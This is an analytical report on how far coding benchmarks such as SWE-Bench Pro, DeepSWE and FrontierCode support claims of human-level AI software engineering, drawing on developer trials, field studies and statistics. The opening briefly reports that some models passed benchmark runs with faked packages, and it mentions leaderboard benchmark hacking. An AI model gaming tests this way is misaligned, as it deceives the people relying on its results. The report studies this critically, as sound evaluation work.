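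The best remedy is to fix the flaw and run the task again. For example, Dan and colleagues found that SWE-Bench Pro scored each patch in the environment the agent had just used, so a script that changed none of the project's code could get full marks. They now apply the patch to a fresh copy and test it there, which exposed runs that Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, had passed using faked packages. This method requires a second environment for every run and doesn't catch a fake inside the patch, so they also audit the patches.

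METR believes the instructions also affect how often a model cheats. Clearer rules might reduce cheating, but the result would then apply to an agent given those rules. A company that gives shorter instructions might see more cheating.

### Harness and budget

A model can score higher without knowing more about software if its harness has better tools, or if it has more time and computing power. A better harness, unlike a remembered answer, can also help with real work, but it is a mistake to credit the model alone with a result that depends on the whole system.

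A tester can detect a harness's effect on the score by running the same model in several harnesses. Gorinova and colleagues collected nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6, with scores ranging from 58.0 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code to 79.8 percent in ForgeCode. Each team submitted its own result, so differences in their settings could account for part of this range. Cheating might also account for some of it, because the Laguna report mentions evidence of benchmark hacking on public leaderboards.

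In a more controlled comparison, Dan and colleagues found smaller effects. They ran three open models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, with the same time limit and network rules. The difference between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved more than 95 percent of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a larger difference. The harness had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another, with pass rates of 97.5 and 96.0 percent.

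The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran every model in one simple harness and blocked access to the project history and GitHub. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5. In the developers' own reports, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7 to 53.4. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, its score rose to 54.7, so the harness accounts for more than half of the gap between CAIS's figure and OpenAI's. A smaller version of the model, GPT-5.4 nano, gained nearly 15 points from the same change.

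**Effort settings.** Many developers let users choose how much computing a model spends on reasoning before it acts. Cursor's results for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual show how much this can matter:

| Effort setting | History and web open | History and web closed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Medium | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| High | 83.1% | 79.3% |
| Extra high | 88.9% | 80.7% |
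| Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |

Moving from low to max effort added 11.7 points with open access but only 7.7 with closed access. About a third of the gain seems to have come from finding more answers. A tester who changed only the effort setting would have attributed the whole gain to better reasoning.

Time limits can also affect scores. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task, while CAIS gave 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit in 78 runs. It passed 65 of them with the code it had written by then, and it might have passed some of the other 13 with more time.

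A claim based on a benchmark should therefore name the model, the harness, the effort setting and the cost, along with any limits on time and access. Otherwise nobody can repeat the test, and a buyer can't tell whether the agent on sale is the one that earned the score. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require most of these details. They also want each submission to include a test that changes something other than the model. Such tests can be expensive, since Dan and colleagues needed 5,778 runs to test three models in three harnesses.

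**Which harness is fair?** Some people argue that the fair test of capability uses the best available harness. A model that fails with poor tools may be able to do the task with better ones, and customers will choose good tools anyway. Human engineers also work with tools they know well, so giving a model an awkward harness could make the human comparison unfair. CAIS instead uses the same harness for every model, because it wants to compare models and different harnesses could also affect their scores. A similar disagreement explains why GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

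Choosing the best harness after seeing the scores biases the reported score upward. Suppose nine harnesses are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest score will still be about 3.7 points too high on average, just by luck. The bias is larger if the developers also adjusted their harnesses to the benchmark's tasks. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, but this requires writing more tasks.

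| Setup | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| One harness and budget for all models | This model does better than that one under these conditions |
| Each developer's own harness | This product does better than that one |
| The best harness found, tested on new tasks | The model can perform at least this well with good tools |
| A customer's own harness, budget and instructions | The agent will perform about this well on similar work for this customer |

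For a claim about human-level capability, the natural choice is to give the agent the best harness, and the engineers compared with it should have their preferred tools too. For a claim that an agent could replace an engineer at a given price, the tester has to use a harness and effort setting that the price covers.

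## Checking test scores against real software work

Even an honest score from a fair harness shows only how an agent did on the benchmark's own tasks, while an employer wants to know how it will do on work that no benchmark contains. Connecting the two requires predictive evidence. If a score measures competence in software engineering, agents with higher scores should also do better on real projects, and testers should be able to forecast how much better.

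To check a forecast, a tester needs an outcome from outside the test. Gorinova and colleagues distinguish fast signals, such as test results, from slow ones, such as merges, reverts (changes that a project later undoes), incident reports and customer feedback. They consider the slow signals closest to the truth but hard to interpret, because people can rarely trace them to one change.

| Outcome | What it can show | How it can mislead |
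|---|---|---|
| Working time | How much labor a task took | People estimate it badly, and faster work may be worse work |
| Accepted changes | A project wanted the code | Reviewers may be rushed, or the agent may get only easy requests |
| Reverts | A project regretted accepting the code | Nobody reverts a fault that nobody has noticed |
| Defects and outages | The code failed in use | Heavily used code reveals more faults than neglected code of the same quality |
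| Maintenance cost | Later changes are cheap or expensive | It takes years to appear and depends on who does the work |
| Finished products | The work reached users | Demand and management decisions matter too |

An agent can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. For example, an agent that writes long, tangled patches may have a high acceptance rate this month but cause expensive maintenance for years.

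### METR's trials with working developers

METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 to find out whether AI tools made experienced developers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each developer listed real issues and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

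The outcome was the developers' own record of their working time, including revisions after code review. They had defined the tasks before the coin toss, so they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still estimated a 20 percent cut. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent, respectively. Self-reports of speedup are therefore weak evidence, even from people who have just spent weeks using the tools.

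The trial also shows why counts of output can mislead. Developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of expected task time when they could use AI. A manager who counted lines would have seen a large gain in productivity, even though the tasks took longer with AI.

METR later noted that the best models of the time could resolve 40 to 52 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. That is compatible with a slowdown, because the effect of an agent also depends on who uses it. If an agent gets a task right 60 percent of the time, and a person takes ten minutes to check the result and redoes the task when it is wrong, a newcomer who would need 60 minutes alone spends 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes on average. A maintainer who would need 15 minutes alone spends 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 16 minutes, slightly more than without the agent. Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on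 issues that the developers knew well. They warned that the result might not hold for unfamiliar code, small new projects or better models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. It estimates that AI cut the new developers' time by 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

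The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 4 of 20 hours, or 20 percent. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks, the trial covers only seven tasks, on which AI saves 1 of 14 hours, or 7 percent.

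METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of about 20 percent under assumptions chosen to favor large effects. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

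Working time also became harder to measure, because some developers did other work while an agent was running. METR is considering several new designs, including one in which each participant uses AI for all tasks or for none. That design would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### Pull requests written by agents

Both trials measured people using AI, but a claim of human-level software engineering is usually about the agent itself, and evidence about one isn't enough to establish the other. A tool can make people much faster even if it can't do any part of their job alone, and an agent that works well alone may still slow down an expert who has to check its work.

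Pull requests on GitHub show agents' own work more directly. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had written by June 2025. They found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Gorinova and colleagues give the agents' acceptance rates as 35 to 64 percent, compared with headline scores above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

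Gorinova and colleagues present these rates as applying to the whole collection, but Li and colleagues based all their case studies on 7,122 pull requests from popular projects, less than 2 percent of the collection. The rates can also be compared only roughly with benchmark scores, because the requests and the agent versions differ. The comparison with people is more useful because it uses 6,628 human pull requests from the same group of projects, though people and agents may have worked on different kinds of changes.

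Acceptance rates also depend heavily on which pull requests a researcher includes. The collection has since grown to 932,791 pull requests, and *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a subset of 33,596 from projects with over 100 stars. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) filtered that subset to about 7,200 and found acceptance rates from 61.6 percent for Devin to 77.9 percent for OpenAI's Codex. It reports 68.0 percent for GitHub Copilot, whereas *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 45 percent.

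These acceptance rates are not a fair way to rank the agents, because people use the agents differently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers assign issues to Copilot, which then opens the pull request itself, while developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly. Those developers can correct or discard bad work before anyone else sees it, so the acceptance rates for these three agents partly measure the developers' judgement.

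The mix of tasks also affects acceptance rates. Suppose projects accept 90 percent of documentation changes and 50 percent of new features from either of two equally good agents. If documentation makes up 80 percent of one agent's work and 20 percent of the other's, and the rest is new features, their acceptance rates will be 82 and 58 percent.

### Field studies of output

In a post about a survey of AI users, METR (2026) describes observational evidence from wide deployment as plentiful and cheap but prone to selection effects. Two field studies from 2026 compare developers' output before and after they started using AI, which is meant to reduce those effects.

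In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI caused only part of this increase. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI had raised a developer's output by about 50 percent by April 2026. Two other methods give average gains of 14 and 18 percent since adoption, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI.

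The extra pull requests don't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The gain was about 44 percent in codebases created since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, where it could be due to chance. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also used old codebases.

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment as part of a review fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Reverts did not become more common, which could mean that quality held up or that people looked less closely. The revert rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, but they can't rule out more defects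 or higher maintenance costs.

**From code to releases.** *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work unattended, relative to output without these tools. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

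| Measure | Relative output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The measured gain is more than 1,600 percent in lines of code but 30 percent in releases. Autocomplete alone accounts for a 40 percent rise in commits, although it can't complete a task without a person.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

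### The Bun port

Averages over thousands of developers can hide what an agent achieves under good conditions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large success involving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript that Jarred Sumner created in the language Zig. In May 2026, he used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines in 11 days into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

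Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated the other files in parallel, and two more copies checked each piece of code for faults. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and Claude needed another 12 hours to fix roughly 1,600 compiler errors. Much of the remaining work went into making the program pass Bun's existing tests.

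Sumner supervised for most of the 11 days. He read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, for example when the agents interfered with each other's files. The port is therefore evidence about a team of agents led by an expert who knew the code extremely well, not about an agent working alone.

Some evidence also comes from outside the project. In July the blogger Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and concluded that Bun's new version was in use on millions of devices. Willison noted, however, that Bun's own users could then get it only in preview builds.

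One success refutes the claim that agents can't carry out a change of this size in a real product, but it is very weak evidence of how often they would succeed. Even if Sumner had announced the attempt beforehand, one success in one attempt would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5 percent. People also rarely publish detailed accounts of rewrites that failed.

The task was unusually well suited to agents. The old code defined what the new code had to do, and the tests contained about a million checks that worked for both versions. Nobody had to find out what users wanted or design a new architecture. How hard the translated code is to maintain will only become clear over several years. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. He has an interest in the result, so similar reports from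 companies that don't sell the model would be useful.

### Weak agents or slow organizations

An agent could write excellent code and still have little effect on how much software gets finished if people need a long time to review the code, agree on what to build or approve a release. A company that hired a hundred excellent engineers and no extra reviewers would have the same problem. Small gains in finished software therefore don't necessarily mean that agents aren't very competent.

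Demirer and colleagues make this argument with a production function in which the output of each stage depends on the work that arrives, *X*, and the human effort at that stage, *H*. A simple version with equal weights is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If both inputs start at 1 and human effort stays there, doubling the incoming code raises output by 21 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, which is roughly the maximum. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any model with such a low elasticity has a similar ceiling.

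The need for review depends partly on the agent's competence, which weakens this defense. Reviewers can approve a trusted colleague's change quickly but need longer for a change with subtle faults. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. However, they didn't go through more rounds of revision, and they may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

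An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying who writes the code and how much review is available. Several companies would randomly assign backlog requests to agents or engineers, and reviewers wouldn't know who had written each change. Agents could revise their work after comments, as engineers do. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would get twice the usual review time.

Suppose teams with normal reviewing time ship 20 agent-written changes a week. If teams with extra time ship 38, and these changes have no more faults than the engineers' changes, review time was the main limit. If they ship only 23, because reviewers send back most of the additional work, the agents' competence was the main limit. The companies should also record the minutes of review per accepted change. If an engineer's change takes 15 minutes to review and an agent's takes 40, the agents are causing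 part of the bottleneck. Recording how long finished changes wait for a meeting or a release date would separate those delays from the ones caused by limited review time or the agents' competence.

### Whether scores forecast outcomes

None of the studies above correlates benchmark scores with real outcomes across a wide range of agents. METR's study of maintainers comes closest, with both a test score and a merge rate for each of five models. But the maintainers judged solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, and five models are too few to measure a correlation. With a sample that small, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99.

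The field data don't show whether any particular benchmark predicts how much a better model helps developers. The company data that He and colleagues used don't record which model each developer used. They looked for jumps in output after three releases of stronger Claude models, but a made-up release date in August 2025 produced an effect just as large. Demirer and colleagues report that the effects they measured follow the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models do help.

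A predictive study could extend the review experiment to about 20 agents, which would narrow the interval around a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.55 to 0.92. Several of the agents should have similar release dates but different scores. Otherwise, scores and outcomes might rise together only because newer agents are better overall.

The researchers would publish their forecasts before the work began. They would then give each agent 100 new requests, drawn at random from private codebases and covering design, maintenance and operations as well as coding. With 100 requests, each acceptance rate would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. After a year, the researchers would count how many changes were still in use, how many defects they had caused and how many hours people had spent maintaining them.

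The tested agents would be out of date by then, but the results would still be useful if the relationship between scores and outcomes held for newer agents. The researchers could check this by fitting the relationship to 15 older agents and predicting the results of the five newest. They should also give a random share of the requests to human engineers. If the engineers' changes did about as well over the year as those of agents scoring 85 percent, that score would correspond to human level for this kind of work, at least until developers began training their agents for the benchmark.

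## Judging a current benchmark against the claim

DeepSWE and FrontierCode, two coding benchmarks from 2026, avoid several faults that researchers found in SWE-bench. DeepSWE comes from Datacurve, which builds training data for coding models, according to AI Engineer (2026). FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. OpenAI and Anthropic used version 1.1 of both benchmarks in their reports on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

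### DeepSWE

People wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects instead of adapting old pull requests. The solutions were never added to the projects, so an agent can't find them in a project's history. Berndt and colleagues describe the tasks as long implementation tasks that require large code changes but have fairly short descriptions. A hand-written program checks what the finished software does, so an agent can name its functions as it likes.

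On the public leaderboard, every model runs in the same simple harness, with a stated effort setting and no internet access. Epoch AI reports that each model attempts the full set four times. Running out of time counts as a failure, but an outage at the model's provider doesn't. The leaderboard's confidence interval shows only how much a score varies between runs on the same tasks, not how much it would change with a different set of 113 tasks.

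Datacurve checked DeepSWE's grading programs when it launched the benchmark. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the company took 30 random tasks each from DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro, collected three attempts per task from ten model configurations, and had a language model judge every patch. DeepSWE's programs accepted wrong solutions 0.3 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1 percent of the time. The figures for SWE-Bench Pro were 8.5 and 24 percent. DeepSWE's results are very good, but Datacurve was auditing its own product, and the 900 DeepSWE attempts cover only 30 tasks. Even if all 30 grading programs were sound, nearly 10 percent of the programs in the whole benchmark could still be faulty.

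*Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) points out that each task comes with its reference solution and grading program. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark, but the answers can also end up in training data. Two models scored 13 and 16 points lower on altered DeepSWE tasks, which may be a sign that this has already happened.

The latest scores come from DeepSeek, which updated its V4.1 Flash model on 17 October 2026. In the company's own tests, the model scored 77 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 74 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 73. TecnoAndroid's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash batte GPT 5.6 e Opus 5* specifies that the benchmark was version 1.1, and Tamindir's *DeepSeek'in Yeni Modeli Bazı Testlerde Claude'u Geride Bıraktı* (2026) notes that no one had independently verified the figures. With 113 tasks, a score of 77 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. If each model had attempted a separate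 set of tasks, chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a difference of about 11 points or more. Because they all attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but it would require each model's result on every task.

### FrontierCode

More than 20 open-source developers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks for the 36 projects they maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that the developers spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to infer the rest from the codebase and the project's guidelines.

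The benchmark is meant to test whether a maintainer would merge the agent's code. Each task has *blocking criteria*, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. A patch that passes gets a weighted score for all the criteria it meets, including the non-blocking ones. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or require that the agent's own tests fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem. A language model judges readability and style.

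In one task, for example, the agent has to add a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output was correct, so the patch would have passed an ordinary test. It failed a blocking criterion because, if someone later changed where the function sends its text, each long warning would be split between two places. Some maintainers might still merge such a patch.

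To check the grading, each task's author tries to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, then tries to write a valid solution that the criteria reject. Lu and colleagues claim an 81 percent improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a reduction in false acceptances and in another as a reduction in grading errors of all kinds. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check the figure.

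On 27 October 2026 Cognition replaced version 1.1 with a harder version that draws on 55 percent more projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores on both:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
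| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

No patch can add more to the score than to the pass rate, so Opus 5.5 must have passed at least 54.6 percent of its attempts on version 1.1. But the result also depends on which tasks Cognition counts. At the June launch, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50.

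SWE-2 is Cognition's own model. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an earlier Cognition model, says that the company applies its principles of good software engineering to both FrontierCode and training. That could give Cognition's models an advantage on its own benchmark, and SWE-2 did fall from third place to sixth when the tasks changed. But Kimi K3 lost slightly more points, so the fall alone isn't evidence of special preparation.

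Neither benchmark's published descriptions include a human score. Cognition's researchers solved some of the FrontierCode tasks to check that the instructions were clear, but Lu and colleagues don't report how well the researchers did. A human score matters a lot because merged human code might not score 100 percent either. In 60 percent of the original tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Opus 5.5 would be ahead of ordinary contributors if they scored 45 percent on version 1.1, but far behind if they scored 80 percent. Cognition could roughly estimate the human score with little effort by grading the merged human patches, at least for tasks that make the same request as the original pull request.

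### How the two benchmarks compare with the criteria

The table shows how well each benchmark supports a claim of human-level software engineering. "Unreported" means that the information does not appear in the descriptions by Epoch AI or Berndt and colleagues or, for FrontierCode, in Cognition's posts.

| Criterion | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| States what it measures | Met | Partly met: "mergeable code", but no defined construct |
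| Covers the main activities | Unmet: mostly implementation | Unmet: mostly implementation, with some testing |
| Compares agents with people | Unreported | Unreported |
| Grades accurately | Partly met: low error rates in its maker's audit | Partly met: extensive checks, but only by its maker |
| Judges quality as well as behavior | Unmet | Partly met: maintainers' criteria, some applied by a language model |
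| Prevents remembered answers | Partly met: original tasks, but public solutions | Partly met: private tasks, but public codebases |
| Prevents looked-up answers | Met: no internet access | Partly met: unfair lookups score zero if detected |
| Controls harness and effort | Met on the public leaderboard | Partly met: recorded, but different for each model |
| Gives the uncertainty from its choice of tasks | Unmet: interval covers repeated runs only | Unreported |
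| Predicts results in real work | Unreported | Unreported |
| Has an independent administrator | Partly met: outsiders can run it | Unmet |

Several FrontierCode entries are based on Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the different harnesses and the penalty for unfair internet use. Cognition also reports each model at the effort setting where it scored best, which makes the scores slightly too high for the same reason as choosing the best of several harnesses.

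DeepSWE's results support, at most, the claim that the best models complete about three quarters of a set of new, fairly long implementation tasks in open-source projects, and that they outperform models scoring at least 11 points lower. Even this claim relies on DeepSeek's figures. FrontierCode supports the claim that the best agents can write code that meets maintainers' written requirements on more than half of its version 1.1 tasks. Engineers would have to attempt the same tasks before either claim could describe performance as human-level.

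### Testing whether an agent is no worse than people

Suppose a developer does collect human results. Its agent passes 80 percent of 500 tasks drawn from 12 repositories, and 46 percent of the 500 tasks come from a single repository. Professionals attempt 100 of the tasks and pass 75 percent of those. The developer wants to claim that the agent is "no worse than humans".

No finite test can show that two success rates are exactly equal, so statisticians use a *non-inferiority test*. The tester decides in advance how large a shortfall would be unimportant, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. Here the allowed shortfall is 5 percentage points, so the agent passes if the whole 95 percent interval for its success rate minus the professionals' lies above −5 points.

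The observed lead is 80 − 75 = 5 points. If all the tasks are independent, the variance of each success rate is p(1 − p)/n:

- Agent: 0.80 × 0.20 / 500 = 0.00032
- Professionals: 0.75 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.001875

The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum, √0.002195, or 4.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.2 points, so the interval runs from −4.2 to 14.2. The agent passes because the lower end is above −5.

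But tasks from the same repository share code, conventions and tools, so an agent that solves one is more likely to solve the others. Suppose the correlation between two tasks from the same repository is weak, at 0.05. An agent that solves one task then has an 81 percent chance of solving another from that repository, compared with 76 percent if it fails the first.

The effect on the error is still large, because one repository supplies so many tasks. The *design effect* is the factor by which such clustering increases the variance:

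design effect = 1 + (Σm² / n − 1) × ρ

In this formula, *m* is the number of tasks in each repository, *n* is the total number of tasks and ρ is the correlation. The large repository has 230 tasks, and the other eleven have about 24.5 each. The squares of these counts add up to about 59,500, and dividing by 500 gives 119. The design effect is 1 + 118 × 0.05, or about 6.9, so the 500 tasks provide only as much information as 72 independent ones.

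| | Independent tasks | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of independent agent tasks | 500 | 72 |
| Standard error, agent | 1.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Standard error, professionals | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Standard error, difference | 4.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 95% interval for the agent's lead | −4.2 to 14.2 | −7.5 to 17.5 |
| Result with an allowance of 5 points | Passes | Fails |

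The second interval includes both a shortfall of 7 points and a lead of 17, so the failed test is inconclusive and doesn't show that the agent is worse than the professionals. With an allowance of 10 points, the agent would have passed both times, which is why the developer has to choose the allowance before seeing the results.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but the agent would fail at any correlation above about 0.011. Spreading the tasks evenly over the 12 repositories would narrow the interval, but it would still run from −5.5 to 15.5. DeepSWE hardly has this problem, because at least 69 of its 91 projects supply only one task each. With the same correlation, its design effect is at most about 1.2.

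The calculation treats the professionals' 100 results as independent, although results from the same person or repository are probably related. If 20 people each did five tasks, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the second interval would widen to about −9.6 to 19.6. The formula also works best with many repositories of similar size. Because one of the twelve repositories is so large, they are equivalent to about four equal ones, so even the wider interval is probably too narrow.

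A different simplification makes the interval too wide. The calculation compares two averages, but the agent also attempted the professionals' 100 tasks. If some of those tasks are hard for everyone, comparing the agent and the professionals task by task would remove part of the random variation.

The claim determines whether to include the clustering. A developer who claims only that the agent is no worse than professionals on these 12 projects doesn't need to treat them as a sample of other projects, so the first interval is closer to the right one. A claim about software projects in general requires the second interval. In both cases, the developer should first correct the pass rates for grading errors, which may differ between agents and people.

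### How an average can hide a failure

A test of several activities also needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose professionals succeed on 75 percent of the tasks in each of seven activities. An agent scores 90 percent on implementation, 85 each on testing and maintenance, 80 each on design and operation, 75 on requirements and 35 on review. Its average is 75.7 percent, slightly above the professionals', but it fails nearly two thirds of its reviews, so a company could not rely on it to approve other people's code.

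Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports the same kind of gap in real results, from a test with 65 of the company's own merged pull requests. The agents passed 80 percent of their trials on changes in Java alone but only 55 percent on changes that spanned Java and C++. A single average would have misled anyone whose work mostly involves both languages.

An average can also hide failures within a task. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports on a benchmark from researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities, with 273 tasks and 2,331 acceptance criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 69.9 percent of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 26.4 percent of the tasks, so most of its work was incomplete. With about 8.5 criteria per task, it would have completed only about 5 percent of the tasks if its failures were independent of one another, so they are concentrated in some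 of the tasks. The researchers chose requests that had given real users trouble, so these tasks are probably harder than everyday work.

One remedy is to keep the scores separate. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* has separate leaderboards for understanding code, writing tests and refactoring, and Shibaev and colleagues prefer a readable profile to a single score. But a claim of human-level performance is a yes-or-no verdict, so it still requires a rule for getting from the separate scores to that verdict.

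An *average rule* lets strength in one activity make up for weakness in another. This suits a company that can give the agent the work it does well and leave the rest to people. A *minimum rule* requires an acceptable result on every activity, much as FrontierCode's blocking criteria set requirements that must be met within each task. It suits the claim that an agent can do an engineer's whole job, because writing excellent code doesn't make up for approving dangerous code.

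The minimum rule also makes a lucky pass unlikely, because an agent that is bad at one activity can pass only by getting lucky on that activity. But good agents often fail. For example, suppose an agent is exactly as good as professionals, and both succeed on 75 percent of tasks in every activity. If the agent and the professionals each attempt 100 tasks per activity, and the agent may not score more than 5 points lower on any activity, it has a 79 percent chance of passing any one activity but only about a 20 percent chance of passing all seven. With 400 tasks per activity, its chance of passing all seven would be 69 percent.

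Allowing a shortfall of 15 points raises that chance to 95 percent with only 100 tasks per activity. But an agent that really was 15 points worse at review would then pass the review part about half the time. A reasonable compromise is to require the agent to pass the non-inferiority test on the average and to fall no more than 15 points behind on any activity. This would exclude the agent that fails most of its reviews, though it could miss smaller weaknesses.

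Human engineers are also better at some activities than others, so the minimum for each activity should be based on the performance of engineers who do all seven. If each minimum were based on specialists in that activity, hardly any human engineer would pass.

### A fuller test

A test of the whole claim could have 700 tasks, 100 for each of the seven activities. About half would come from private company code, and maintainers of open-source projects would write new tasks for the other half, as they did for FrontierCode. Companies do license private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases, on work such as billing and tax calculations. Using 70 codebases with ten tasks each would keep the design effect to 1.45, if the correlation is again 0.05.

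The organizers would keep the tasks private, replace a third of them each year and publish the retired ones so that outsiders could check the grading. Partly automating the process makes it easier to replace tasks. At Snowflake, a script does everything except write the task descriptions, which lets the benchmark keep up with the company's code. People also need to be tested on the new tasks. Opus 5.5 scored nine points lower on FrontierCode 2.0 than on version 1.1, but without human scores on both versions, nobody can tell how much harder the new tasks are for people.

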